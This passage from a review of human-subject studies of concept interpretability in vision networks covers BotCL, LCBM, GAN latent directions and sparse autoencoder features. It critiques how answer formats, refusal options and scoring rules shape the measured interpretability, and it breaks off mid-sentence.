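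The researchers tested six clusters from each network. Each display had 16 images, eight of cats and eight of dogs. To avoid unusual cases at the extremes, the researchers ranked the 512 images by activation and began at position 100 instead of using the top-activating images. The display should therefore be less likely to make a cluster look more interpretable than it is.

Twenty-four people from Brazil and France took part, 11 of them computer experts. They chose from 13 proposed concepts to say which animal part the bright regions showed, answering separately for cats and dogs. BotCL's participants had to find one description for all ten images of a concept, whereas these participants could answer "ear" for the cats and "muzzle" for the dogs, which is roughly what happened for one cluster. Separate answers can reveal that a cluster combines different parts in different animals, which a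 single answer would hide.

The paper doesn't mention a "none" option. "Background" seems to have partly served this purpose, since Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues interpret that answer for one cluster as a sign that the cluster didn't detect cats well. But a participant who saw bright patches on the animals and found nothing in common among them would still have had to name a part.

According to the researchers, one or two of the 13 concepts received most of the votes for each cluster, and experts and non-experts agreed. Having one or two concepts receive most of the votes is a weak criterion. Suppose two labels get 26 percent of the votes each and the other 11 share the rest equally. The cluster would meet the criterion, but two people would give the same answer only about 16 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if they chose at random. Actual agreement may have been far higher,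 but we can't tell how high from "most of the votes."

The larger problem is that people gave similar answers for different clusters. "Eye" was among the main answers for at least one of the two animals in almost all 12 clusters, and "muzzle" in most of them. Participants may have been right each time, because a network that separates cats from dogs could well rely on the face. But because the answers were nearly the same everywhere, agreement on them is weak evidence of what any single cluster represents. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues made no comparison between concepts like BotCL's and showed no random highlights as a control, so we can't tell how often people would answer "eye" for any bright patch on a cat's face.

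A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how much highlighting can influence the labels people choose. Twelve people labelled single images from five clusters in each of two networks, choosing from 14 labels. Each cluster appeared in two versions, one with the researchers' own highlighting and one with LIME, an older method that highlights the image segments with the most influence on a decision. For one network, the most common label covered on average 54 percent of a cluster's images with the researchers' highlighting and 40 percent with LIME, a difference of one or two images in a cluster of ten.

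For one cluster, the most common answer was "eyes" with the new highlighting and "mouth" with LIME. At least one of the displays must have misled people about what the cluster responds to most, and a list of body parts contains a plausible answer either way.

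## Free names with a "no pattern" answer: the LCBM study and its retest of BotCL

Wang and colleagues gave participants a list because free descriptions are hard to compare. Two years later, in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis and colleagues (2025) tested BotCL's concepts without a list, alongside those of their own network, LCBM (Learnable Concept-Based Model). BotCL did much worse than LCBM. The list may have made BotCL look good in the earlier study, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

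### What an LCBM concept contains

A BotCL concept passes a single number to the classifier, but an LCBM concept can pass much more. For each image and each concept, a small network computes a concept embedding c, a list of 128 numbers. LCBM compares it with a learned reference for that concept, the prototype t:

π = σ(c · t)

The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and π is the probability that the concept is present. LCBM switches the concept on with probability π and off otherwise. If the concept is on, the classifier can also use the concept's embedding. Training rewards correct classification and accurate redrawing of the image from its concepts. Training also keeps the share of images in which a concept is on close to a preset value.

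The larger capacity improves accuracy. With 30 concepts for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, LCBM classified 57.8 percent of the images correctly and BotCL 33.6 percent. An ordinary network without a concept layer reached 57.6 percent.

It also limits what a name can explain. De Santis and colleagues mention that the embedding of a "vehicle" concept could hold the vehicle's colour and size. If participants all write "vehicle", they have named what activates the concept but not these details, which the classifier may use. None of the study's tasks tests whether people notice them.

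### Three tasks and three ways to refuse

Seventy-two people, mostly men and mostly in their twenties, each answered 18 questions, half about LCBM and half about BotCL. The images came from each model's "dictionaries". LCBM's dictionaries contain the seven training images that most activate each concept.

| Task | Images shown | Answer | Way to refuse | Score for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Five, one of which does not belong | The intruder | "None" | Error |
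| Completion | Four from one concept | Another image from the same concept | "None of the above" | Error |
| Naming | A set from one concept | One or two words | "no pattern" | Not stated |

In the completion task, the wrong options come from other concepts in the same dictionary, so the task is easier when a model's concepts differ more from one another. LCBM's Tiny ImageNet dictionary includes flowers and plants, long thin objects, large mammals, and close-ups of small animals, which are easy to tell apart. If BotCL had two concepts that both contained large mammals, a wrong option could fit as well as the right one, which is the problem Laina and colleagues had with hard negatives. The LCBM paper prints none of BotCL's dictionaries, so readers can't check how much its concepts overlap.

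Top-activating images can make a concept look better than it is. One example is an LCBM dictionary from a network that learned to add pairs of handwritten digits. The strongest images for the concept "9" all contain two nines, but if both digits are drawn uniformly at random, only about one in 19 pairs with a nine has two. Double nines are easy to name, but these images don't show whether the concept also responds reliably to a nine next to a four.

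### What it costs to answer "None"

A participant who picks the wrong image may have seen a pattern the researchers did not intend, while one who answers "None" may have seen no pattern at all. Counting both answers as errors hides which problem the concept has.

"None" is also ambiguous in the intruder task. De Santis and colleagues meant it for people who could not choose, and every question contained an intruder. But someone who thinks all five images belong together could also answer "None" to mean there is no intruder. That person has found a pattern, though a broader one than the researchers had in mind.

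The scoring rule also penalises caution. Suppose two people each recognise the intruder in 40 percent of the questions. If one answers "None" to the rest, they score 40 percent, while the other guesses among the five images and scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52 percent. The same people answered questions about both models, so general differences in caution largely cancel out, but not if people answer "None" more often for one model than for the other.

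The none rates would make it possible to estimate this effect. If everyone who refused had guessed instead, the gap between the models would have been

gap with guessing = reported gap − g × (none rate for BotCL − none rate for LCBM)

Here g is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.2 for the intruder task. If participants had refused half of the BotCL questions and a tenth of the LCBM questions, guessing instead would have reduced the gap by 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points. The paper doesn't report refusal rates, so the actual correction is unknown. It would reach its maximum of 20 percentage points only if participants refused every BotCL question and no LCBM question.

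### Comparing names by their embeddings

For the naming task, De Santis and colleagues compared the embeddings of the names, much as Colin and colleagues did for longer descriptions. The similarity of two names a and b is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical names score 1 and unrelated names score close to 0. The score for a pair like "person" and "face" depends on the encoder, the program that produces the embeddings.

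The encoder, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, converts a text into 384 numbers. De Santis and colleagues call it multilingual, but Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, tags it as English. An English encoder may not match the Italian "fiore" with "flower", so if participants answered in more than one language, both models' scores would probably be lower. De Santis and colleagues don't report which language or languages the participants used.

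A low similarity doesn't always mean that someone misunderstood the concept. One LCBM concept from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, contains animals and objects on dark backgrounds. One person could write "animals" and another "dark background". Both would describe something in the images, but the encoder would probably give the two answers a low similarity.

High similarity can be misleading in the other direction. Another concept from the same collection contains animals on light backgrounds, and people could write "animals" for both, just as they could write "ocean" for several of ACE's clusters. The researchers could have corrected for this by also comparing names that people gave to different concepts:

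corrected similarity = (similarity within concepts − similarity between concepts) / (1 − similarity between concepts)

This correction for chance follows the same idea as Krippendorff's alpha. Raw similarity lacks this correction, so a model with many animal concepts has an advantage over one with more varied concepts.

### When two people write "no pattern"

"No pattern" answers raise the same problem as BotCL's "None of them" answers did. Any two of them are identical texts with a similarity of 1, so a concept that nobody understands can score well unless the researchers remove these answers.

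Suppose that eight people each name two concepts:

- For concept A, two write "flowers", two write "plants", and the others write "garden", "roses", "leaves" and "petals".
- For concept B, six write "no pattern", one writes "animals" and one writes "dark".

Assume that different but related names have a similarity of 0.5 and unrelated ones 0.1. Eight people form 28 pairs. For concept A, two pairs are identical and 26 are related, which gives (2 + 26 × 0.5) / 28 = 0.54. For concept B, 15 pairs consist of two "no pattern" answers and 13 are unrelated, which gives (15 + 13 × 0.1) / 28 = 0.58.

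| Treatment of "no pattern" | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it as an ordinary name | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Remove it | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Count every pair containing it as 0 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

If "no pattern" counts as a name, concept B, which six of eight people couldn't name, scores higher than the concept everybody could name. Removing the "no pattern" answers fixes this but leaves only one pair of names to compare for concept B. If only one person had named it, it would have no score, and the average would exclude the least understandable concept without any indication. The researchers would therefore still need to report the none rate, the share of people who answered "no pattern".

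De Santis and colleagues don't state how they treated "no pattern" answers, but their results suggest that either they didn't keep them as names or most people did write a name for BotCL's concepts. LCBM's names were more similar than BotCL's by up to 0.35. The figure in the conference version of the paper has axis labels at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 but not at 0.6, so LCBM's average must be below 0.6. If the gain of 0.35 is the difference between the bars, BotCL's average must be below 0.25. Had the researchers kept the refusals as names, pairs of "no pattern" answers could then have made up at most a quarter of BotCL's pairs, which means that fewer than half of the answers for BotCL were "no pattern".

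LCBM would probably still score higher than BotCL under any of the three treatments of "no pattern" answers. If people gave that answer more often for BotCL, keeping those answers would have raised BotCL's score and made the gap look too small. The treatment matters more for explaining BotCL's low score. If the researchers removed the "no pattern" answers, the low score means that the people who named BotCL's concepts disagreed about them. If they counted those answers as 0, the low score could mean that most people saw no pattern, while the few who did see one agreed.

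### How large the gains are

De Santis and colleagues report gains over BotCL of up to 25 percent for finding the intruder, up to 64 percent for completing a set and up to 0.35 for the similarity of names. The percentages are almost certainly percentage points, because elsewhere they describe an increase in classification accuracy from 6.6 to 57.8 percent as "up to a 50% increase", although the relative increase is far larger.

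"Up to" suggests that the gains varied across image collections, but the paper doesn't report results for each collection, and the figure has only one pair of bars per task. The stated gains may be the differences between those bars or the largest gains for a single collection or question.

If the completion gain is the difference between the two averages, BotCL scored at most 36 percent, because LCBM's score can't exceed 100. In the published example, the right answer is the fourth option, so guessing among the images would give at most 25 percent. BotCL therefore did poorly in absolute terms as well as relative to LCBM. On the intruder task, BotCL could have scored as high as 75 percent.

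The paper doesn't give the number of questions per task either. If the researchers divided the 18 questions evenly, each person answered three per model and task. Three questions are enough to compare the models within each person, but too few to measure how well any one person understands a model, because the only possible accuracies are 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent.

Together, the participants would have given 72 × 3 = 216 answers per model and task. If the answers were independent, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 9 percentage points between the models, and both accuracy gains are well above that.

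They are unlikely to be independent, however, because participants probably saw the same questions. At least some naming questions must have been shared, since comparing names requires several people to name the same concept. If everyone answered the same 18 questions, each accuracy would be based on three questions. The paper prints LCBM dictionaries for five image tasks, with 85 concepts in total, and adding 69 participants would not make three concepts more representative of those 85.

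Because there are only three questions, one can change a model's average by up to 33 percentage points. The 25-point gain in the intruder task could therefore come from one BotCL question that nobody could answer. The 64-point gain in the completion task would need at least two such questions. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers selected the concepts, so it is hard to judge how likely either is.

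### What changed besides the answer format

Wang and colleagues had reported a much more favourable result for BotCL, with discovery rates above 80 percent. The two studies differ in at least seven ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | De Santis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Fixed list with "None of them" | Two image tasks, and free names with "no pattern" |
| Display | Ten top images with highlighted regions | Dictionary images, with no mention of highlights |
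| Images | Single digits and birds | Apparently single digits, pairs of digits and small photographs |
| BotCL version | Redraws digits; groups birds by class | Groups images by class |
| Concepts tested | All 28 active ones | A selection, possibly three per task |
| Participants | 20 or 30 paid online workers per concept | 72 people, recruitment not described |
| Comparison | Hand-made and random concepts | LCBM |

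The display may matter most, because BotCL's concepts are often parts of an image. Wang and colleagues note that a concept can cover the same pattern in samples of different classes. For example, a concept for the lower end of a vertical stroke could include a 4, a 7 and a 9. People can see what these digits share when the strokes are highlighted, but without the highlights, "no pattern" is a reasonable answer. LCBM's dictionaries tend to group images by their main subject or background, so missing highlights would affect its concepts less.

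The training labels also changed. BotCL learned to tell ten digits apart in the original study, but in the retest it learned to tell odd digits from even ones or to add two digits. The retested version of BotCL is rewarded in training for giving images of the same class similar concept numbers. When the classes are "odd" and "even", a 2 and an 8 should therefore activate similar concepts, although people see two different digits. LCBM has no such rule, and its concepts matched the ten digits.

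A comparison without participants gives this explanation some support. De Santis and colleagues matched each model's concepts with existing human labels and calculated an F1 score, which is 1 if a concept is active in exactly the images that have the label. LCBM scored 0.88 and BotCL 0.47 on the odd-even task, 0.60 and 0.40 on CIFAR-100 (photographs of 100 classes), and 0.55 and 0.37 on birds. The gap is largest on the odd-even task, where the training labels don't show the categories people would use. But the version of BotCL that redraws images also scored 0.47 on that task, so the rule about classes can't be the only cause.

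BotCL also had fewer concepts per class in the retest, with 30 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, compared with 20 for 50 bird species in the original study. Wang and colleagues observed that concepts tend to be coarser when there are fewer of them, and recommended adjusting the number to each image collection. In their test with artificial shapes, reducing the number from 15 to 5 lowered BotCL's purity, here a measure of whether a concept covers only one of the relevant shapes, from 0.744 to 0.453. De Santis and colleagues deliberately kept the number small to avoid overloading users, which is sensible but made the retest harder for BotCL than the original study.

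In each study, the team that built the better-scoring model also ran the test and chose the questions and the comparison. Wang and colleagues compared BotCL with random highlights, which are easy to beat. In the retest, people answered questions about BotCL and LCBM in the same survey. After a clear set of flowers from LCBM, a mixed set from BotCL may have looked less coherent than it would have on its own.

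The two studies therefore provide little evidence about the effect of replacing a list with free names. The retest does show that having to find words doesn't fully explain BotCL's weaker results, because it also did worse in the two tasks where people only chose images. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers could show BotCL's original 28 concepts, with the same highlights, to two groups of similar participants. One group would choose from the list and the other would write names, and both could decline to name a concept.

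## Building the vocabulary from free descriptions: directions in an image generator

Researchers can ask one group of people for free descriptions and build a list of labels from the words that recur, instead of writing the list themselves as Wang and colleagues did for BotCL. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) built such a vocabulary for an image generator. They collected 5,120 descriptions, split them into single words, and tested those words on other people.

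### Moving a picture along a direction

The program, BigGAN, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of network that turns random numbers into realistic images. This version had learned from photographs of 365 kinds of scene. It takes a list of random numbers z and a class y, such as "kitchen", and returns an image G(z; y). A direction d is a second list of numbers that one adds to z:

changed image = G(z + 6d; y)

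Every direction has length 1, so the factor 6 sets the step size. One step might cover a cottage in snow and also darken the sky. Nobody has labelled the directions, so each is a discovered concept, but here people name a change instead of a group of images.

Random directions tend to alter many things at once, so Schwettmann and colleagues searched for directions that leave the output of one layer of the generator almost unchanged. They searched several layers to get different kinds of change, because later layers control finer details. They kept the directions for different layers at right angles to each other, then added directions at right angles to all of these to include changes that the search had excluded. They found 20 directions for each of 64 random starting points, or 1,280 in total. Because the search selects for changes that people can recognise, the results don't describe a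 typical direction.

The same question applies to diffusion models, a newer type of image generator. *ELROND* (2026) describes finding directions in them with a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis. According to *SCALEX* (2025), earlier unsupervised methods for these models require someone to inspect the images and decide what each direction means.

### From sentences to terms

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the original image next to the changed one and were paid six cents to describe the difference in one or two sentences. Each direction appeared in four kinds of scene (cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets), and each of these 5,120 pairs received one description. Schwettmann and colleagues don't report how many workers took part or mention an option for workers who saw no clear change.

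One worker wrote of a cottage, "Snow is added and the sky is electric blue with eerie dark clouds", and added that it looked colder. After cleaning, this became a list of eight terms: snow, sky, electric, blue, eerie, dark, cloud, cold. The cleaning has four steps, as set out in the *Supplemental Materials for Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021):

1. A program corrects misspellings, unless it finds no similar word.
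2. It reduces words to a basic form, such as "clouds" to "cloud".
3. It deletes words for the setting, such as "scene", and for the kind of scene, such as "lake".
4. A script looks for words that signal an increase, such as "added" or "more", or a decrease, such as "removed" or "less".

The last step is necessary because a direction can also take something away. One worker described a lake with "less green" foliage, and another noticed that a kitchen window was gone. The script assigns such terms to the opposite direction, −d, so "less green" along d counts as "green" along −d, and the missing window counts as a window added by −d.

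The worker never saw the image for −d, so this assumes that the change works in reverse. It often does, as when the researchers later subtracted the direction for "winter" and a spring scene appeared. But subtracting "blue" produced orange, so people may describe the same change as either "less blue" or "more orange". A script like this can also misread a phrase such as "fewer dark clouds", which could mean fewer clouds or lighter ones. The researchers found that the script worked well enough but report no error rate.

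The cleaned descriptions contained 2,800 different terms, of which 1,372 occurred more than once. Only 122 occurred in all four kinds of scene. Of the 152 terms that people used more than 20 times, 48 percent were attributes such as "brighter", 32 percent were objects and 20 percent were about geometry, such as "angle". The vocabulary also includes words for mood that researchers might not have thought of. For example, Schwettmann and colleagues show on their project page that the direction for "welcoming" adds chairs and supplies to a kitchen.

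### How similar the descriptions are

One description per pair can't show whether people agree, so the researchers collected ten descriptions for each of 600 directions. They did the same for 600 random directions and for 600 from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the generator's internal features vary most.

| Directions | Different words | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
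| Random | 2,316 | 8.86 | 0.375 |
| Principal components | 2,975 | 8.24 | 0.343 |
| Layer search | 3,156 | 7.17 | 0.393 |

BLEU measures how many words and word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings, so "darker" and "dimmer" can count as similar. Descriptions of the directions from the layer search have the lowest BLEU and the highest BERTScore. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that people used more varied words for these changes but meant more similar things.

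The scores fit that reading but don't establish it. The BERTScore advantage over random directions is only 0.018, and the researchers give no margin of error. Neither score corrects for chance agreement. People used the fewest different words for random directions, so those descriptions may have matched more often because people wrote much the same thing about every pair.

A narrower question gives more uniform answers. In *Explaining in Style* (2021), people watched four animations of the same change to faces or pets and named the most prominent change in one to four words. The changes came from a generator trained to explain a classifier's decisions. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the change with the largest effect on perceived age, and for all but one of the changes, all the descriptions shared a word. These people had four examples of each change and a familiar subject, while Schwettmann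 and colleagues' workers had a single pair of images and could mention several things.

### One direction for each word

A sentence about snow, dark clouds and cold describes one direction, but a vocabulary needs a separate direction for each word. Schwettmann and colleagues assume that the directions for words add up:

d(tall red building) ≈ d(tall) + d(red) + d(building)

They then look for the word directions that best reproduce all the annotated directions at once. In the formula below, each row of W represents a description and has a 1 for every term it contains. The matching row of D is the direction that the worker saw, and each row of E is the unknown direction for one term. The method chooses E to minimise

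‖WE − D‖² + 100‖E‖²

The first part measures the error in reproducing the annotated directions. The second part penalises word directions for their length, which keeps the method from relying heavily on a term that occurs only a few times. If a term always stood alone in its n descriptions, its direction would be the sum of the n annotated directions, divided by n + 100. The sum would keep what those directions have in common, while their differences would tend to cancel.

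The method can separate two words only if people sometimes use one without the other. If every worker who wrote "snow" also wrote "cold" and vice versa, both words would get the same direction. The sum also ignores which adjective describes which noun, so it is the same for a red roof with white walls and a white roof with red walls.

Based on what people wrote, each resulting direction combines many of the directions that the search discovered. If the direction for "green" works, the generator can consistently make a scene greener, but this doesn't mean that any of the original 1,280 directions stood for "green" alone.

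### Finding the change that a word describes

To test the words, the researchers showed workers a new image, four changed versions of it and one word, and asked them to choose the version that matched the word. One version used the direction for that word, and each of the other three used the direction for a randomly chosen word. Each word had three sets of images, and five workers judged each set. As in Laina and colleagues' description test, people had to use the words, and the expected score from guessing was known, here 25 percent.

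| Test | Correct | Adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| New image of the same kind of scene | 66% | 0.55 |
| Different kind of scene | 39% | 0.19 |
| Two words combined | 44% | 0.25 |

Within the same kind of scene, people can clearly recognise many of the words. Schwettmann and colleagues report that people recognised 94 percent of them more often than guessing would predict. That criterion is lenient with only 15 answers per word, because four correct answers are enough to pass and guessing alone would achieve that 54 percent of the time. An unrecognisable word would therefore fail only 46 percent of the time, so if 6 percent of the words failed, as many as 13 percent may have been unrecognisable.

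The researchers write that people still recognised the concept "a majority of the time" in a different kind of scene, but the average recognition rate was 39 percent. Part of the difficulty is that some combinations of concept and scene, such as appliances added to a lake, would require an image unlike anything in the training photographs.

The result for combined words is also weaker than it may appear, because people could have scored 44 percent even if nobody saw both changes. If the target was "tree" and "greener", one wrong option combined "tree" with another word, and a second combined "greener" with another word. Someone who recognised only one of the two words could rule out two options and would choose correctly half the time.

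Workers did poorly with some of the most frequent words. In cottages, they matched "green" correctly every time but "color" only 20 percent of the time. Yet a simple classifier could tell the "color" direction from others in 92 percent of cases. The direction evidently had a consistent effect, but people couldn't tell from the word which effect to look for, because "color" can describe any change of colour. The word recurs often for the same reason.

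This test would exclude "color", which a list based on frequency alone would include. In a study like BotCL's, researchers could therefore have one group describe the concepts, a second test the words, and a third choose from the words that passed, with the option "None of them". Schwettmann and colleagues carried out the first two steps, but their second group started with a word and picked an image. The third group would have to find a word for an image, which may be harder.

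### What the cleaning removes

Of the 2,800 terms, 1,428 occurred only once, and the researchers focus on the others. The wrong options in their test were words that people had used more than five times, which suggests that the tested words were also used that often. For each kind of scene, only about 140 to 180 of more than 1,000 terms were that common.

A word can be rare because few images show the change, or because people have several words for it. The cleaning merges different forms of a word but not synonyms, which Ghorbani and colleagues merged by hand. If three workers see the same gloomy cottage and write "eerie", "creepy" and "sinister", their answers may become three rare terms even though the workers agree.

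Splitting sentences into single words also loses the meaning of compounds. "Electric blue" is a particular shade, but the vocabulary stores "electric" and "blue" separately. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge a related simplification, since "red" means a different colour in "red hair" than in "red brick".

The method also doesn't record disagreement between workers. If one worker sees a foggier lake and another would have seen a smaller one, the collection contains only the first answer. Even with ten descriptions, the method would add up the words without recording that people had noticed different things. A term can therefore work well in the final test even though few people would have chosen it for the original images.

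### Typed names for ordinary objects

People converge more when they name objects. Pont-Tuset, Gygli and Ferrari (2019), in *Natural Vocabulary Emerges from Free-Form Annotations*, had 124 people click on the objects in 15,100 photographs and type the most specific name they could for each. At least five people worked on every photograph, and the whole group typed 729,469 labels.

A program corrected the spelling, found the main noun and looked it up in a large catalogue of physical objects. The clicks helped with synonyms and ambiguous words. If one person typed "bun" and another clicked on the same spot and typed "food", the program could match "bun" to the bread rather than the hairstyle. In a sample of 100 labels that the program had matched to a single entry, 89 matches were correct.

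The labels came to 4,020 classes, and the 100 most frequent classes accounted for 74.2 percent of them. The top five were tree, sky, man, hair and wall. Pont-Tuset and colleagues then reduced these classes to shorter lists, using two measures:

coverage = (labels that match an entry or a narrower kind of it) / (all labels)

specificity = (labels that match an entry exactly) / (labels covered)

Suppose people typed "dog" 60 times, "labrador" 30 times and "cat" 10 times. A list with only "animal" has 100 percent coverage and 0 percent specificity. A list with "dog" and "cat" also has 100 percent coverage, but its specificity is 70 percent. The researchers' best list of 80 entries scored higher on both measures than the image collection's predefined list of 600 classes.

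This convergence is stronger across the whole collection than within single photographs. Each person named about 7.5 classes per photograph, and five people together named 19.7, so on average fewer than two of the five named each class. All five agreed on only 1.4 classes per photograph. Much of this difference must come from people clicking on different objects.

When researchers choose the object, people on average agree strongly on its name. Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda (2020), in *Object Naming in Language and Vision*, drew a box around one object in each of 25,000 images and collected about 35 names for it. People used 5.7 different names per object, but usually preferred one. For one object, 53 percent wrote "cake" and 19 percent wrote "food". A later analysis, *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming*, found that most of the noise in these data came from people disagreeing about which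 object the box was meant to mark.

### Twenty people and 343 concepts

In Eschner, Kramml and colleagues' *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026), twenty students and staff from IT-related fields spent about 45 minutes with 100 generated images of people in different occupations. Their task was to report any similarities or differences between the images, apart from the occupations. They wrote 698 labels without marking any objects, and two of the researchers split and merged the labels into 343 concepts.

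About 60 percent of the concepts came from only one participant each, and none came from all 20. The most frequent were "male" (15 people) and "female" (14). Concepts that few people mentioned included walkie-talkies, open hands and illness.

Part of the contrast with the object names comes from the way the studies count. The 60 percent is a share of different concepts, while the 74.2 percent is a share of all labels. Counting different terms gives a long tail of rare ones in all three studies:

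| Study | What people typed | Different terms | Rare terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pont-Tuset and colleagues | Names of objects they clicked on | 4,020 | 62% had fewer than 10 labels |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Changes between two images | 2,800 | 51% occurred once |
| Eschner and colleagues | Anything that 100 images share or differ in | 343 | About 60% came from one person |

Eschner and colleagues' participants look less idiosyncratic if we count labels rather than distinct concepts. About 206 concepts came from only one person each, which is roughly 30 percent of all labels if the total stayed near 698 after splitting and merging.

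The share of concepts that only one person mentions also depends on the number of participants. If each participant had a 5 percent chance of mentioning any given concept, 59 percent of the concepts mentioned by a group of 20 would come from just one person. With 200 participants, almost none of those concepts would, although rarer concepts would begin to appear.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the tasks. Someone who clicks on a tree has already chosen what to name, and English has an ordinary word for it. Eschner and colleagues' participants first had to decide what to name, such as a hat, a pose, the lighting or the decade a photograph seemed to come from. They also had to leave out the occupations, which most of them would probably have named first. Describing a change between two images falls between these tasks, because everyone looks at the same pair but can pick out different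 parts of the change.

Concepts that only one person mentions can still be valid. Eschner and colleagues had 146 online workers check each of the 343 concepts against every image, and the workers found all but 11 in at least one image. At least three workers judged each pairing of a concept with an image. Only 1.4 percent of the pairings needed a further opinion, though many must have been easy, such as "walkie-talkie" with an image that plainly contains none. A fixed list limited to concepts that at least five of the 20 participants mentioned would have included only 24 of the 343.

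## Asking people to judge a supplied label or rating: studies of neurons and sparse features

The 146 workers who checked Eschner and colleagues' concepts only had to judge whether an image contained a concept someone else had named. Studies of neurons, the single units of a network, often use this format because software can now label every neuron and someone has to check the labels. In a variant without labels, people only rate whether a display makes sense to them.

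Many of these studies are about the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's embedding as a weighted sum of fixed directions, and each of these directions is a feature.

### Yes, maybe or no

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared features with neurons in vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them together. For each layer, the researchers rated 640 displays, drawn at random from features and neurons, without knowing which was which. Interpretability was scored as one point for "Yes", half a point for "Maybe" and zero for "No", and each rating came with a brief explanation. Because the researchers were used to such displays, they also had 16 people from outside the field take part. Both groups rated features as more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

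The acknowledgements thank all 16 participants by name, so they may well have been acquaintances of the researchers. That makes the blind design important, because a participant who wanted to help couldn't favour the features without recognising them.

Very different reactions can produce the same average rating. A display scores 0.5 if all 16 people answer "Maybe", or if eight see a clear pattern and eight see nothing. People can also answer "Yes" without agreeing on the pattern, just as they could be highly confident without agreeing in Colin and colleagues' study. One person could explain a display as "fur" and another as "brown", and both answers would add a full point.

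Features in the middle layers scored lower than those in the early and late layers. The researchers found that many middle-layer features represented abstract things, such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point, and took considerable effort to interpret. A "No" for one of these may only mean that the rater didn't spot the pattern in the time they were willing to spend.

The display also made a difference. Features in the early layers looked meaningless until the researchers could see which patch had activated them. One responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lines up with the grid of patches rather than being split across several. A rater who answers "Yes, corners" has understood the display but would still wrongly predict how the feature responds to many corners.

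### Unclassified and uninterpretable

The same researchers annotated 200 features in each layer of three transformers, about 6,600 in total, and grouped similar ones into categories such as colours, lines and objects. They refined the interpretations by repeatedly checking one another's work. This probably made the annotations more accurate, but readers can't tell from the finished set how often the annotators disagreed at the start.

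In any sorting of this kind, some features fit none of the categories. BotCL gave people a single none option for these, which merged two cases that separate labels would distinguish. "Miscellaneous" would mark a clear pattern outside the categories, and "Uninterpretable" would mark no visible pattern.

Suppose 40 of 200 features fit no category, so the none rate is 20 percent whatever the reason. If 35 of the 40 are miscellaneous, annotators understood 195 features, or 97.5 percent, and the researchers mainly need more categories. If 35 are uninterpretable, annotators understood only 165, or 82.5 percent, and more categories would hardly help. Which of the two labels a feature gets still depends on effort, since a feature for vanishing points counts as uninterpretable until someone notices what the images share.

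### Rating the images and the name separately

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, had already separated these questions for named features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions and therefore places words and images in the same embedding space. Software named each feature after the closest of 20,000 common English words.

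The survey covered 15 features and, for comparison, nine of CLIP's own neurons. For each feature or neuron, participants saw a word and the four images that activated it most from each of three collections, 12 images in all. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether the images shared an understandable concept and whether the word described that concept. They could answer "Not Applicable" only to the question about the word. Rao and colleagues circulated the survey internally and received 22 responses.

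Participants found the features more consistent than the neurons, and the features' names generally more accurate. Some features had consistent images but a poor name, which a single rating would not have shown. Rao and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary was partly responsible for the poor names. The software named two different features "tree". When the researchers added longer phrases to the vocabulary, one became "christmas tree" and the other "tree in field". When they removed "tree" instead, the names changed to "ornaments" and "branches". Participants who gave a name a low rating may therefore have done so because the vocabulary, which they never saw, lacked a better one.

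The two ratings aren't independent, however, because participants saw the word while they judged the images. People who see "window" above 12 photographs know to look for windows, and a wrong word can lead them to look for the wrong thing. Ratings for consistency fell as the match between a feature's direction and its word got worse. Rao and colleagues conclude that some features have no concept that people can understand, but the worse names may also have lowered the ratings. Asking about the images before revealing the word would have avoided this problem.

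"Not Applicable" answers can also make a name look better than it is. If 14 of 22 people see no common concept and answer "Not Applicable", the name can still seem excellent because the other eight rate it 4.5 on average. Rao and colleagues reduce this risk by plotting the accuracy of each name against the consistency of its images.

### How a label can fit every top image and still be wrong

Participants in this survey saw only the images with the strongest response. Such a display can hide that a label is too broad, as "animal" was for the unit that responded to pets, or too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to 1,000 images in a collection of 50,000. All 1,000 show cats, and the 20 with the strongest response happen to show tabby cats. The collection contains 20,000 images of animals, of which 1,250 show cats and 125 show tabbies. The neuron responds to 100 of the tabby images.

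| Label | Top 20 images that fit | Activating images that fit | Fitting images that activate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 20 | 10% | 80% | 0.28 |
| Cat | 20 | 100% | 80% | 0.89 |
| Animal | 20 | 100% | 5% | 0.17 |

People who see only the top 20 images will accept all three labels. But "tabby cat" misses 900 of the 1,000 images that activate the neuron, and "animal" covers 19,000 images that don't activate it. The last column, calculated by treating the neuron as either on or off, is low for these two labels and high for "cat".

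In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 ways of scoring a label could detect when it was too narrow or too broad. They made correct labels too narrow by deleting half of their matches at random, and too broad by adding extra matches. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 passed, including correlation. Scoring only the top images failed, and so did the common compromise of combining top images with a few random ones. If an overly broad label fits only 5 percent of all images, a random sample of five will include no matching images 77 percent of the time, so the fault will usually go undetected.

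The same group then based a study with people on the correlation. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, define it as

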